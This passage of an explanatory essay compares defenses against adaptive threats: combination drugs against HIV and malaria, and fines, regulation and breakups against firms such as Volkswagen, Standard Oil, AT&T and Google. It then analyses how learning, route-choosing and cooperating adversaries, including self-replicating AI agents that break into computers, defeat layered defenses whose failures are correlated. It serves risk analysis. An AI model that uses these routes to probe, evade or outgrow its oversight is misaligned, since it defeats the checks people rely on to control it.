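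Feder and colleagues examined a trial in which 327 people took lamivudine, stavudine and the protease inhibitor nelfinavir. Within two years, 79 of them had resistant virus. In 35 people it resisted only one drug, which was always lamivudine. In 36 it resisted two, which were lamivudine and nelfinavir in all but one person. It resisted all three in only 8. The virus seemed to evolve resistance to the drugs one at a time and in a regular order, as if the patients had taken them in sequence. When Feder and colleagues examined virus from 6,717 people on various three-drug treatments, they again found many whose virus had only one or two mutations.

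Cross-resistance is the simplest way for this to happen. If one mutation defeats two of the three drugs, the virus needs only two mutations to resist all three. Given the number of infected cells in the table, a virus with both arises every 11 days, instead of every 1,000 years when three mutations are needed. Doctors therefore combine HIV drugs from different classes, which attack different steps in the virus's life cycle, because resistance to one class generally gives no protection against another. Resistance to one drug can extend to others in its class. For example, the most common mutation that gives resistance to lamivudine also gives some resistance to abacavir, a drug of the same type. Bacteria are harder to deal with because many have mutations that protect against several kinds of antibiotic.

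Missed doses can produce the same result even when the drugs are unrelated. Each drug leaves the body at its own speed, so after a missed dose, the longest-lasting one may be the only one still working. As its level falls, it passes through a range of concentrations, called the mutant selection window, in which resistant virus can grow but ordinary virus cannot. Someone who skips many doses in a row may have a lower risk of resistance than someone who skips a few, because once every drug is gone, ordinary virus outgrows the mutants. The patient becomes ill again, but the drugs can still treat the virus.

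The drugs also reach some parts of the body better than others. Moreno-Gamez, Hill and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect drug penetration leads to spatial monotherapy*, modeled a patient taking two drugs. Most of the body receives both, a small area receives only one, and another, the sanctuary, receives neither. Mutants resistant to one drug keep arising in the sanctuary, but ordinary virus grows slightly faster there and crowds them out. Some of the mutants migrate to the area with only that drug, where ordinary virus cannot compete with them. They multiply, and a few of their descendants acquire a mutation for resistance to the other drug and spread to the rest of the body.

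The area with one drug can be tiny and still matter. Over a long treatment, the model predicts that this stepwise route produces more failures than the double mutation does once

(size of the area with one drug) / (size of the area with both) > μ/s

where μ is the mutation rate and s is the cost of a resistance mutation. With the values that Moreno-Gamez and colleagues chose for HIV, a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000 and a cost of 5 percent, an area one five-thousandth the size of the rest is enough. They also found that if doctors cannot get rid of the sanctuary, they may do better to leave it without any drug than to reach part of it with just one. That would let some virus keep growing, but with less risk that a resistant strain takes over the whole body.

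In both situations the drug that lasts longest or spreads furthest is the most vulnerable to resistance, because it is most often left to work alone. The remedy is to use better partner drugs. A second group of 326 people in the lamivudine trial took a longer-lasting, better-penetrating protease inhibitor instead of nelfinavir. Only 19 developed resistance, compared with 79 in the nelfinavir group, although both groups took the same lamivudine.

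It is less clear whether missed doses or body sites that the drugs reach poorly do more harm. Feder and colleagues modeled each and simulated 1,500 patients per model for ten years. In the missed-dose model, resistance appeared one drug at a time and lamivudine failed first, as in real patients. But nearly all of the resistance appeared in the first year, whereas records of 2,692 people in British Columbia show that it continued to emerge after five years or more. The body-site model reproduced late resistance to lamivudine but never produced resistance to the other two drugs.

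Tuberculosis gives a further reason for caution about the body-site explanation, because resistance can increase even where several drugs are present if their concentrations are too low. *The within-host evolution of antimicrobial resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis* describes patients whose treatment for resistant tuberculosis had failed. Only a minority of the diseased areas in their lungs had been exposed to just one effective drug. Resistance had increased in areas that several drugs reached, all at low concentrations.

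### Malaria

Chloroquine failed as a malaria treatment, then sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine did, and combinations based on artemisinin became the standard treatment, according to the World Health Organization's *World malaria report 2025 partner briefing* (2025). Each combination pairs an artemisinin drug with a partner drug that acts more slowly.

The two drugs overlap for only part of the treatment. According to *Understanding the global rise of artemisinin resistance*, the artemisinin reduces the number of parasites over the first three days and the partner drug clears the rest. Artemisinins leave the blood within hours of a dose, but some partner drugs remain for weeks. If another mosquito infects the patient in that time, the new parasites are exposed only to the partner drug. Malaria specialists had nevertheless hoped that pairing the drugs would prevent or at least delay resistance to artemisinin.

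Partial resistance to artemisinin appeared first in Southeast Asia and has now reached much of Africa. Partially resistant parasites take longer to clear, though treatment usually still works. WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) lists four African countries with confirmed partial resistance: Eritrea, Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania. In December 2025, WHO counted at least eight where it was confirmed or suspected. *Emerging Artemisinin Partial Resistance in Southern Africa* (Martinez-Vega, Ishengoma and Gosling, 2026) describes another cluster in Angola, Namibia and Zambia, where 7, 33 and 47 percent of parasites at the sites tested had a mutation linked to resistance.

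So far this has done limited harm to patients. *How Should We Treat Severe Malaria* (Rosenthal, Kamya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed two studies of Ugandan children in hospital. Resistant parasites cleared more slowly, but children infected with them were no more likely to die or return to hospital. *Africa cannot afford to wait for malaria treatment failure* (Pindolia, Martinez-Vega and colleagues, 2026) describes the present stage as the one before treatment failure, because Southeast Asia also went through it before the combinations failed there, once parasites could also resist the partner drugs.

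Researchers are now testing combinations of three drugs. The largest completed trial, published in 2020, had 1,100 patients in eight countries. In Cambodia, Thailand and Vietnam, a standard pair of an artemisinin and piperaquine cured 48 percent of patients, while the same pair with mefloquine cured 98 percent. This is weak evidence that three drugs will hold off resistance, because many parasites in the region already resisted both of the original drugs. Mefloquine probably cured many of the patients with little help from the other two, so adding it was close to switching to a new drug after the old ones had stopped working well.

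The researchers chose mefloquine partly because resistance to it seemed to conflict with resistance to piperaquine, which would make it hard for parasites to acquire both. *Tolerance of Plasmodium falciparum mefloquine-resistant clinical isolates to mefloquine-piperaquine* reports that mefloquine-resistant parasites from patients could tolerate the two drugs together. If such parasites are common, adding mefloquine as a third drug gives less protection than one would expect from the number of drugs.

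In most of Africa the partner drugs still work, so a triple combination would start from a better position. A trial in Mali, *Artemether–lumefantrine–amodiaquine or artesunate–amodiaquine combined with single low-dose primaquine*, assigned people aged 10 to 50 to one of five treatments, two of which contained an artemisinin and both partner drugs. It measured how many mosquitoes became infected from the participants' blood two days after treatment began. This helps in judging transmission, but only years of use could show whether the extra drug slows resistance. In *Dose‐Optimization of a Novel Co‐Formulated Triple Combination Antimalarial Therapy*, Tarning, White and Dondorp (2025) worked out doses for a pill containing all three drugs, which would also keep patients from taking one drug without the others.

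### A pathogen cannot prepare

Drug combinations depended on two conditions. A mutation that gave a pathogen resistance to one drug had to give it no resistance to the others, and the pathogen had to encounter all the drugs in the same place at the same time. Doctors can do a good deal to meet both conditions by choosing unrelated drugs, matching how long they last and how far they spread through the body, and helping patients take every dose.

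Drug combinations have never been used against a pathogen that could plan ahead. The mutation that makes HIV resistant to lamivudine also slows its growth when the drug is absent, so selection keeps the mutation rare until a patient takes lamivudine. In Moreno-Gamez and colleagues' model, partially resistant mutants repeatedly die out in the sanctuary because they grow slightly less well there. Dormant cells preserve some old mutants for years, but which ones they preserve depends on the drugs the patient has already taken, not on future prescriptions.

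An adversary that could anticipate the drugs would have a reason to keep those mutants. It could accept slower growth in the sanctuary while it worked out how to get past each drug in turn, which would be easier if failed attempts revealed which drug had stopped it. It could wait to send copies into the rest of the body until they could survive the whole combination. It could therefore solve three problems separately instead of waiting for three rare mutations to coincide.

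## How do regulation and antitrust restrain firms?

Unlike a pathogen, a firm can study a defense before facing it. Its managers can read a law, estimate the chance that regulators will catch them breaking it, and hire lawyers to look for a way around it. This makes firms harder to restrain in some ways, but it also lets governments influence them with threats. Regulators set rules for how firms may operate and punish firms that break them. Antitrust authorities act against firms that use their market power to keep rivals out, and can ask a court to order changes to a firm's structure.

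### The arithmetic of deterrence

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as an economic choice. In Becker's model, people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. For a firm that cares only about average profit, the condition is simple. If a scheme brings in G, and the firm has a probability p of having to pay a penalty F, its expected profit is G − pF. The penalty therefore deters the firm only if

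F > G / p

If a firm would gain $100 million from a violation and has a one-in-four chance of being punished, the penalty must exceed $400 million to make the violation unprofitable on average. A fine equal to the gain would leave the firm $75 million ahead on average. If the chance of punishment fell to one in 20, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion.

In this formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Many judges believed that the chance mattered more. Becker showed that this is true only of offenders who like risk, and that for offenders who dislike it, the size of the penalty matters more. Since inspectors cost money and fines raise it, a government might be tempted to inspect rarely and punish severely.

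The law limits how large a fine can be. Under a common U.S. federal ceiling, cited in the Department of Justice's 2017 plea agreement with the carmaker Volkswagen, a criminal fine can be at most twice the gain from the crime or twice the loss it caused. A fine of twice the gain deters a firm on its own only if the chance of paying it is above one half. If that chance is one in four, a scheme that gains $100 million would bring $50 million in fines on average, so lawsuits, lost sales and the threat of prison would have to supply the rest of the deterrence. A firm also cannot pay more than it owns. If it has $150 million, a $400 million fine deters it no more than a $150 million one. The managers who approve a scheme may also have collected their bonuses and retired before anyone discovers it.

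### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Volkswagen reduced its chance of punishment by building cars that could recognize the official test. American regulators measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, with its wheels turning on rollers, while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. Over that schedule, a diesel car was allowed to emit no more than about 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. The fixed procedure made cars easy to compare, but every manufacturer also knew exactly what a test looked like.

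Volkswagen's diesels contained software of a kind regulators call a defeat device. It monitored the car's speed, engine running time, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. If the readings matched an emissions test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it cut them back, which saved fuel or exhaust-cleaning fluid and reduced wear on the parts.

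Routine checks on cars already in use did not reveal the problem. The Environmental Protection Agency tested only a few dozen of these cars a year, manufacturers did much of the other testing, and both used laboratory procedures that the software could recognize.

The tests that did reveal it began because the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to show European governments that diesels built to strict American limits could be clean on the road. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes how the group hired West Virginia University to test three cars with portable equipment on routes through California and, for one car, on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers that reached Washington State. The university received only about $69,000 for the project, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

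Two of the cars were Volkswagens. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Both had met the limit in the California regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road as well, so neither faulty equipment nor diesel engines in general could explain the difference.

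Getting an explanation still took a long time. The university's engine research center dates the road tests to the spring of 2013 and the final report to May 2014 (CAFEE, 2019). Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it announced a voluntary recall to update the cars' software. California tested updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Prosecutors later alleged that a 2014 software update, which Volkswagen presented as an improvement, made the cars better at detecting tests. The company's engineers admitted to the defeat device on September 3, 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for the next year's diesels.

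In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over about 590,000 cars sold in the United States (U.S. Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*). The Local reported that this came on top of $17.5 billion in other American settlements, much of it for car owners. The total is about $37,000 a car, more than most of the cars had cost new. Prosecutors also indicted six executives and employees. Five were thought to be in Germany, which rarely extradites its citizens. The sixth was arrested at the end of a vacation in Florida and sentenced to seven years in prison.

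A penalty this large did not prevent a scheme that lasted about a decade. If managers expected the scheme to earn $1 billion, the formula implies that a $21.8 billion penalty would have deterred them only if they put the chance of paying it above one in 22. They had reason to think the chance was lower, because the official tests could not detect the scheme. They also had little reason to expect so large a penalty. In 1998, seven companies whose truck engines polluted more on the highway than in tests had paid civil penalties totaling only $83 million, though fixing the problem cost them much more.

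Regulators responded by making tests harder to recognize. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency warned manufacturers that it might add tests to look for defeat devices, and the European Union began requiring road tests for new models two years later. Manufacturers can still design cars for tests whose details they know, but on an ordinary road a car's software has far fewer signs that it is being tested.

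### Breaking firms up and ordering them to behave

A fine may do little if a firm keeps earning more from excluding its rivals than it loses in court. Courts in antitrust cases can therefore order a conduct remedy, which changes how the firm behaves, or a structural remedy, which changes the firm itself, usually by splitting it. Suppose a railroad owns a coal mine and charges competing mines more to carry their coal. A court could order it to charge every mine the same, but someone would have to check its prices for years. If the court made it sell the mine, the railroad would no longer have a reason to overcharge the other mines.

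Courts have seldom broken up a single firm that grew on its own. *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall, 2001) examined 336 civil cases that the American government won or settled between 1890 and 1996. Structural remedies followed in 95 of them, but most of these split up recent mergers, dissolved groups of colluding firms or only restricted which businesses a firm could enter. Only three broke up a firm that had gained its power without merging or colluding. Such a firm may have no obvious dividing line. One judge declined to split a shoe machinery maker partly because it had only one plant.

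Standard Oil was easier to divide because it was already a collection of companies. According to the government, it controlled about 90 percent of the American oil business by the early 1880s. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order separating it into more than thirty firms. Crandall finds that the breakup had no discernible effect on prices or output. New oil fields in Texas, Oklahoma and California had already let in competitors. These competitors' share of refined products was about 15 percent in 1899, and by 1911 they supplied a third of the country's gasoline and more than two thirds of its fuel oil. The court also left the new companies with the same owners, who received shares in each. *Titan Agonistes* (2004) reports that John D. Rockefeller's fortune tripled after the ruling, and that the main events of the case had no statistically significant effect on stockholders' returns.

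Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, reach a more favorable conclusion about the Standard Oil breakup. They estimate that patents in oil-related technologies rose about 15 percent afterward, compared with similar fields. Both findings could be right, since a breakup might encourage invention without making oil cheaper. The price evidence is also hard to interpret, because the spread of cars and then the First World War increased demand for gasoline in the same years. Crandall was a consultant to Microsoft, which was fighting a breakup order at the time, though that does not make the price data wrong.

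The breakup of AT&T in 1984 is better evidence, because the government had already tried conduct remedies on the same firm. AT&T's Bell System provided more than 85 percent of local telephone service in the United States and also sold long-distance calls and telephone equipment. Competitors in those two businesses needed to connect to Bell's local networks and complained for years that it shut them out. AT&T had settled an earlier antitrust suit in 1956 by agreeing to license its existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that this produced a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, competitors could use Bell's inventions but still had trouble reaching its customers.

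The government sued again in 1974, and in 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local networks, which became seven independent companies. These companies had no stake in AT&T's sales and began buying from other suppliers. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, supplied 92 percent of the Bell companies' equipment in 1982 and 58 percent in 1986. They estimate that the breakup increased the number of American patents by 19 percent in the technologies where Bell had been active, even though Bell's own patents fell by about 24 percent.

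Crandall agrees that the AT&T breakup worked but argues that it was overkill, because a rule giving every long-distance company equal access to local networks would have had the same effect. However, regulators had spent decades trying to open these markets with rules. A better rule might have worked, but AT&T would still have had a reason to resist it.

The breakup did not end the need for supervision either. The settlement barred the new local companies from several businesses, including making equipment. They initially filed 35 to 40 requests a year with the court for exceptions, and by 1993 the average pending request was about four years old.

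### Google

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in web search, where it had an 89 percent share. Google paid phone makers and browser developers to make its search engine the default, including $20 billion to Apple in 2022. According to the department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), Mehta found that the contracts covered half of all searches, kept rivals from getting the user data they needed to improve, and gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine. Google argues that Apple and others chose its search engine because it was the best, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*.

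In September 2025, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, because he did not think the illegal contracts had contributed enough to the monopoly to justify a sale. He banned exclusive contracts instead and ordered Google to share some of its data with qualified competitors. Google must also supply them with search results and advertisements for five years, so that they have something to offer while they build their own search engines.

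Google is still allowed to pay to be the default as long as its partners can choose a different default every year. Mehta acknowledged that partners would have a reason to stay with Google because it could pay the most, and that this might weaken the other remedies. But he worried that banning payments would hurt the phone makers and browser developers that depend on the money, and said he could reconsider if competition did not recover.

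Both sides have appealed. Google wants the court to throw out the whole ruling, while the government wants the ban on payments but is no longer seeking the sale of Chrome. The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026). *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that at a hearing on October 30, Mehta was troubled that preparations for the remedies were still dragging on nearly a year after his final orders. Nobody can yet judge whether the remedies will restore competition. In a separate case over Google's advertising technology, a judge in Virginia also rejected a breakup and ordered changes in conduct, in a decision unsealed in September 2026.

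### Other ways for a firm to respond

A firm can follow the wording of an order and still defeat its purpose. In 2021, a judge ordered Apple to stop preventing app developers from telling users about other ways to pay. Apple then let developers link to other payment options but charged up to 27 percent on purchases made through those links, only slightly less than its usual 30 percent, so most developers had little to gain. The judge held Apple in contempt in April 2025. The News International's *Apple vs Epic* reports that the Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on January 11, 2027. Apple argues that the order never mentioned commissions, so charging them could not violate it. If the Court agrees, judges will have to anticipate more of a firm's possible responses when they write an order.

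Lobbying can change the rules or discourage officials from enforcing them. In 1976, AT&T promoted a bill that would have protected its long-distance monopoly. Well over a hundred members of Congress sponsored it, but it never passed. In 1981, the Defense Department and others in the Reagan administration pressed William Baxter, the official in charge of the antitrust case against AT&T, to settle. Baxter held out until the company agreed to the breakup, but a less stubborn official might have accepted much less.

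Standard Oil's smaller competitors also lobbied, and they persuaded several states to ban companies from cutting prices in one area unless they cut them everywhere. Crandall suggests these laws may have helped keep refined oil expensive while crude oil became cheaper.

Standard Oil escaped Ohio's courts by moving control to New Jersey. In 1892, Ohio's supreme court ruled against the trust through which nine trustees controlled 84 companies. According to the government's complaint, as summarized in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Co. v. United States*, the trustees only pretended to dissolve the trust. They transferred the stock of 64 companies to the other 20, which they still controlled. Ohio went back to court in 1897, and two years later the owners put the whole business under a company in New Jersey, where the law let one corporation own others. Ohio could do little about that,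 and only a federal suit reached the whole business. When New Jersey tightened its law in 1913, many other firms moved to Delaware.

### What the defense relied on

Regulation and antitrust depend on a defendant that a court can identify and that remains responsible for what it did. Some small firms escape responsibility by closing and reopening under new names. Volkswagen's plea agreement guarded against a larger version of this by letting prosecutors require any buyer of its main businesses to take on its obligations, and block a sale meant to evade them. A court cannot summon a computer program, so it would have to act through someone responsible for the program, such as a developer with legal duties.

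Authorities must also be able to take or withhold something the defendant values. Volkswagen had dealers, customers and money in the United States, and could not sell its next diesels there without approval. Regulators questioned the company for more than a year without getting a confession, then got one by threatening to withhold that approval.

Firms also depend on people, who can talk to investigators, refuse to take part or go to prison. One Volkswagen engineer pleaded guilty in 2016 and agreed to help investigators, and the company's plea also obliged it to cooperate. Investigators could detect the cheating from road tests, but they needed witnesses and internal messages to establish who had planned it and why.

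Finally, antitrust works only if the firm doesn't change faster than the courts can follow. The case against Standard Oil lasted from 1906 to 1911, and breaking up AT&T took ten years, but both firms were still in much the same business at the end. Google's market changed more during its case. Chatbots were not serious competitors to search engines when the suit began, but by 2025 Judge Mehta considered AI companies a potential threat to Google's dominance and included them in the remedies. In 1969, the government sued IBM for monopolizing the computer industry. When it dropped the case in 1982, IBM no longer sold any product it had offered when the case began.

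## Does success against each property add up to success against all of them?

Each of the four defenses depended on something its target could not do. A defender facing a combined system could use several defenses at once, hoping that whatever got past one would fail at the next. If each of three defenses lets through one attempt in ten, the three together should let through one in a thousand.

Multiplying the odds like this is correct only if an attempt's chance of getting past one defense is independent of its chance of getting past the others. The odds must also stay the same however often the adversary tries and however many copies of it there are. A classic worm comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but an adversary that learns, chooses its targets and cooperates does not.

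### Learning from failure

Suppose a program has to pass three barriers to reach a new machine. It has ten methods for each barrier, only one of which works, and on every try it picks one method per barrier. If a failed try reveals only that it failed, the program has to search among 1,000 combinations. It needs 1,000 tries on average if it guesses at random, or about 500 if it keeps a list and never repeats a combination.

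If the program can tell which barrier stopped it, it finds the method for the first barrier after ten tries on average and keeps using that method while it works on the second. Passing all three takes an average of 28 tries rather than 30, because the try that passes one barrier also tests a method at the next. A fourth barrier would add only nine tries, whereas it would raise the blind program's total from 1,000 to 10,000.

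The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave a more extreme example in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), where he describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion tries to open it. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the correct setting, about 500 tries are enough.

Making copies shortens the wait further. A hundred blind copies working at once get through 1,000 tries in about ten rounds. Ten copies that can tell which barrier stopped them, and that share their results, need at most three. In the first round, they each test a different method for the first barrier. In the second, they all use the method that worked and test the ten methods for the second barrier, and in the third they do the same for the last one. Without sharing results, each copy would have to work out the methods for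 itself.

An adversary that learns also gives defenders less time to notice an attack. Suppose they spot one failed try in a hundred and shut the adversary out for good once they do. A blind adversary fails so often that it gets in before being spotted only about 9 percent of the time, compared with about 77 percent for one that learns.

After the first success, the adversary's descendants can inherit the three methods, so identical barriers elsewhere will not slow them down. Blind replicators can also pass on what worked, as drug-resistant HIV does with its mutations, but they usually take much longer to get through the first time.

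Defenders can partly control what a failure reveals. A login page that distinguishes an unknown username from a wrong password lets an attacker work on the two separately, so many websites give the same message for both. Defenders can also change the barriers. If they changed all three working methods after every failed try, what the learner had found out would be useless, and the learner would again need 1,000 tries on average. But legitimate users also have to get through the barriers, which limits how often defenders can change them.

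### Choosing the weaker route

Suppose defenders stop 99 percent of attempts on one route into a network and 80 percent on the other. If attempts are evenly split, defenders stop 89.5 percent overall. An adversary that knows which route is less well defended will always use that one, and defenders will stop only 80 percent of its attempts. Raising the success rate on the better-defended route from 99 to 99.9 percent would improve the average slightly but make no difference to this adversary.

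That gap can determine whether a population grows. Suppose each copy makes eight attempts before defenders remove it, and each successful attempt produces one new copy. If the copies pick routes at random, the reproduction number is 8 × 0.105, or 0.84, and the population dies out. If they all take the weaker route, it is 8 × 0.2, or 1.6, and the population grows. Defenders who had measured their success against a worm that picked routes at random would wrongly conclude that they could contain one that always took the weaker route.

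Selection can also shift a population onto the weaker route without any planning. Suppose there are 100 copies, half using each route, and their descendants always use the same route they did. The 50 on the weaker route leave 80 descendants and the 50 on the stronger route leave 4, so the population falls to 84. Over the next two generations it rises to 128 and then 205, nearly all on the weaker route. An adversary that had identified the weaker route in advance would have grown from the start.

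An opponent's ability to choose also changes how defenders should spend limited resources. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares defending sites against chance and against an adversary, assuming that each extra unit of spending on a site has the same effect as the last. The best policy against chance is to concentrate resources on the sites where they do the most good, whereas an adversary calls for spreading them to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing resources proportionally.

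Suppose a storm would cause $100 million in damage at the largest of three ports, $80 million at the second and $30 million at the smallest. In any year, a storm has a 30 percent chance of striking the second port and a 10 percent chance of striking each of the others. The defender has 60 units of protection, each of which reduces the damage at one port by $1 million.

| Where the defender puts the 60 units | Expected storm damage per year | Damage if an attacker picks the worst port |
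|---|---|---|
| All at the second port | $19 million | $100 million |
| 40 at the largest, 20 at the second | $27 million | $60 million |
| In proportion to potential damage | $26 million | $71 million |

The best plan against storms leaves the largest port unprotected, and the best plan against an attacker does worse against storms than either alternative.

Defenders often face both strategic and natural threats, as when a health service has to prepare for both bioterrorism and ordinary outbreaks. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, works out the best allocation of resources in several settings, including this one. In another, the defender can also use measures such as border defense and intelligence, which protect every site at once. In a third, the defender is unsure which targets the attacker prefers, as might well be the case with a combined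 system.

Zhuang and Bier (2007) developed a similar model to balance protection against terrorism and natural disasters. They criticize the "all-hazards" approach to emergency planning, which seeks measures that work against every kind of emergency, because it does not explicitly account for how terrorists would study and respond to those measures. A defender usually has to commit first, and the attacker then sees what is protected. Powell's *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009) shows that in this situation the defender should make the attacker's best option as poor as possible, even if the two sides value the targets differently.

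A self-replicating adversary with enough copies does not have to choose which port to attack. If it can strike all three at once, the damage comes to $150 million under any of the three plans in the table, so spreading protection to discourage an attack on the largest port no longer helps. Defenders would do better to spend on something that protects every port, or on limiting the number of copies.

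### Strength in numbers

In the calculations so far, more copies made more attempts, but each attempt was no more likely to succeed. If copies can work together, each attempt also becomes more likely to succeed. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a population of AI agents that break into computers to set up more agents. An agent counts as a member only if it is running and can help add others, so a stored copy of a model's parameters does not count.

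The model divides time into intervals, each long enough for one attempt. Suppose first that the agents work separately. Each agent's attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ new agents on average. In each interval, the population also loses a share μ of its agents because defenders shut them down or they run out of computing power. The population grows if κq > μ, or equivalently if q > μ/κ. This condition doesn't depend on the population's size, since doubling the number of agents doubles both the additions and the losses.

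Now suppose that all N agents work together on one attempt per interval, which succeeds with probability p(N) and, if it does, adds κN agents. The expected change in each interval is

N[κp(N) − μ]

The population therefore grows when p(N) exceeds μ/κ. If larger teams succeed more often, a shrinking population could have grown had it started larger, even with each agent no more capable.

To say how fast p(N) rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through branching possibilities. Each further step into the search multiplies the number of paths to explore, but resolves a fixed share of the cases that would otherwise have failed. If N agents can do N times as much useful searching, this gives

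p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate measured in a team of size N₀, and β is how much the agents gain by collaborating. Every doubling of the team multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β).

In the worked example, a team of 16 succeeds 10 percent of the time, μ/κ is 0.2 and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the team reduces the chance of failure by only 2.4 percent. But after nearly five doublings, at about 463 agents, the success rate reaches 20 percent, which equals μ/κ, so a population larger than that will grow. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, for instance, a population of 16 agents would shrink by 5 percent per interval on average, while one of 10,000 would grow by about 4 percent.

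This is a strong Allee effect, which also makes small populations of some animals keep shrinking even after hunting stops. It is named after Warder Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish exposed to toxic silver survived longer in a group than alone.

A developer who tested 16 of these agents would correctly find that they could not sustain themselves, but would be wrong to assume the same of 10,000. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover teams of at most 16. They recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, while measuring how p(N) changes, and repeat the measurements for each new model.

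The critical size is very sensitive to the other numbers. If the team of 16 succeeded 15 percent of the time instead of 10, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 90. If defenders removed agents faster, raising μ/κ from 0.2 to 0.25, it would rise to about 2,900, and at 0.3 it would be about 21,000. Defenders could therefore make a large difference with a modest improvement, but small measurement errors could also put the estimated critical size far from the real one.

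Existing data cannot settle this. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test that required writing working attacks on known software flaws. They got β values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In the worked example, those values would put the threshold from about 1,800 down to about 90. Crawley and Tanaka warn against extrapolating from three team sizes, and the test did not involve setting up new agents.

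Several of the model's assumptions favor growth. One is that agents can divide up the work without wasting any of it. When Crawley and Tanaka let useful work grow more slowly than the team, the threshold in their example rose to about 1,700. When they assumed a bottleneck, such as a single coordinator with limited capacity, it rose only to about 550, but no population could grow if β was below about 0.026. When they assumed that crowding made very large teams less productive, only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grew.

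The model also assumes unlimited resources, so the agents never run short of computers to break into. In reality they eventually would, but a limit of a million machines wouldn't stop them from reaching the threshold if it were 463.

The assumption that losses are constant matters more. A larger population would probably leave more traces and provoke a stronger response, so μ might rise with N. In the worked example, each doubling of the population adds only about two percentage points to its chance of success. If each doubling also raised μ/κ by slightly more than that, the population would never start to grow, whatever its size.

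Another assumption is that one success lets the whole population expand in proportion to its size. This is reasonable if the agents find a flaw that all of them can use, but not if they steal a password to a single computer.

Finally, the equation describes averages, and with only one joint attempt per interval, luck can matter a lot. Suppose again that κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1. A population exactly at the threshold succeeds one time in five. It shrinks by 10 percent after each failure and grows by 40 percent after a success, so four failures and one success leave it about 8 percent smaller. The average stays level only because a few lucky populations grow very large. With these numbers, a typical population would need to be well above 463 to sustain its growth, although a lucky one could do so starting below that.

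### Defenses that fail together

Defenses can also fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, because they share weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten layers of protection that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together once in ten billion times, but if the same conditions defeat every layer, they fail together one time in ten, as often as a single layer would.

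Software engineers have tested how independent such failures are. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. The method works best if different programmers make different mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random cases.

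The programs were very reliable individually, and 23 of them gave correct results in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed together.

The students had not copied from one another, and programs from both universities had the same faults. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Others remembered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody. They also suggest that testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. If so, well-tested defenses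 might be especially likely to share the weaknesses that remain.

Knight and Leveson studied one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and they did not conclude that the method was useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents had written in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together 429 times, whereas 115 such failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common fault, which many programs shared, was calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different agent or programming language did not reliably prevent it.

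Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per million for a single program to 131 for a majority vote across all possible groups of three. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very unreliable program, which had failed more than 10,000 times. The worst groups failed 419 times, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

Failing 419 times in a million is very good when the cases are random, but an adversary that knew about the circle mistake could submit a case that triggered it every time.

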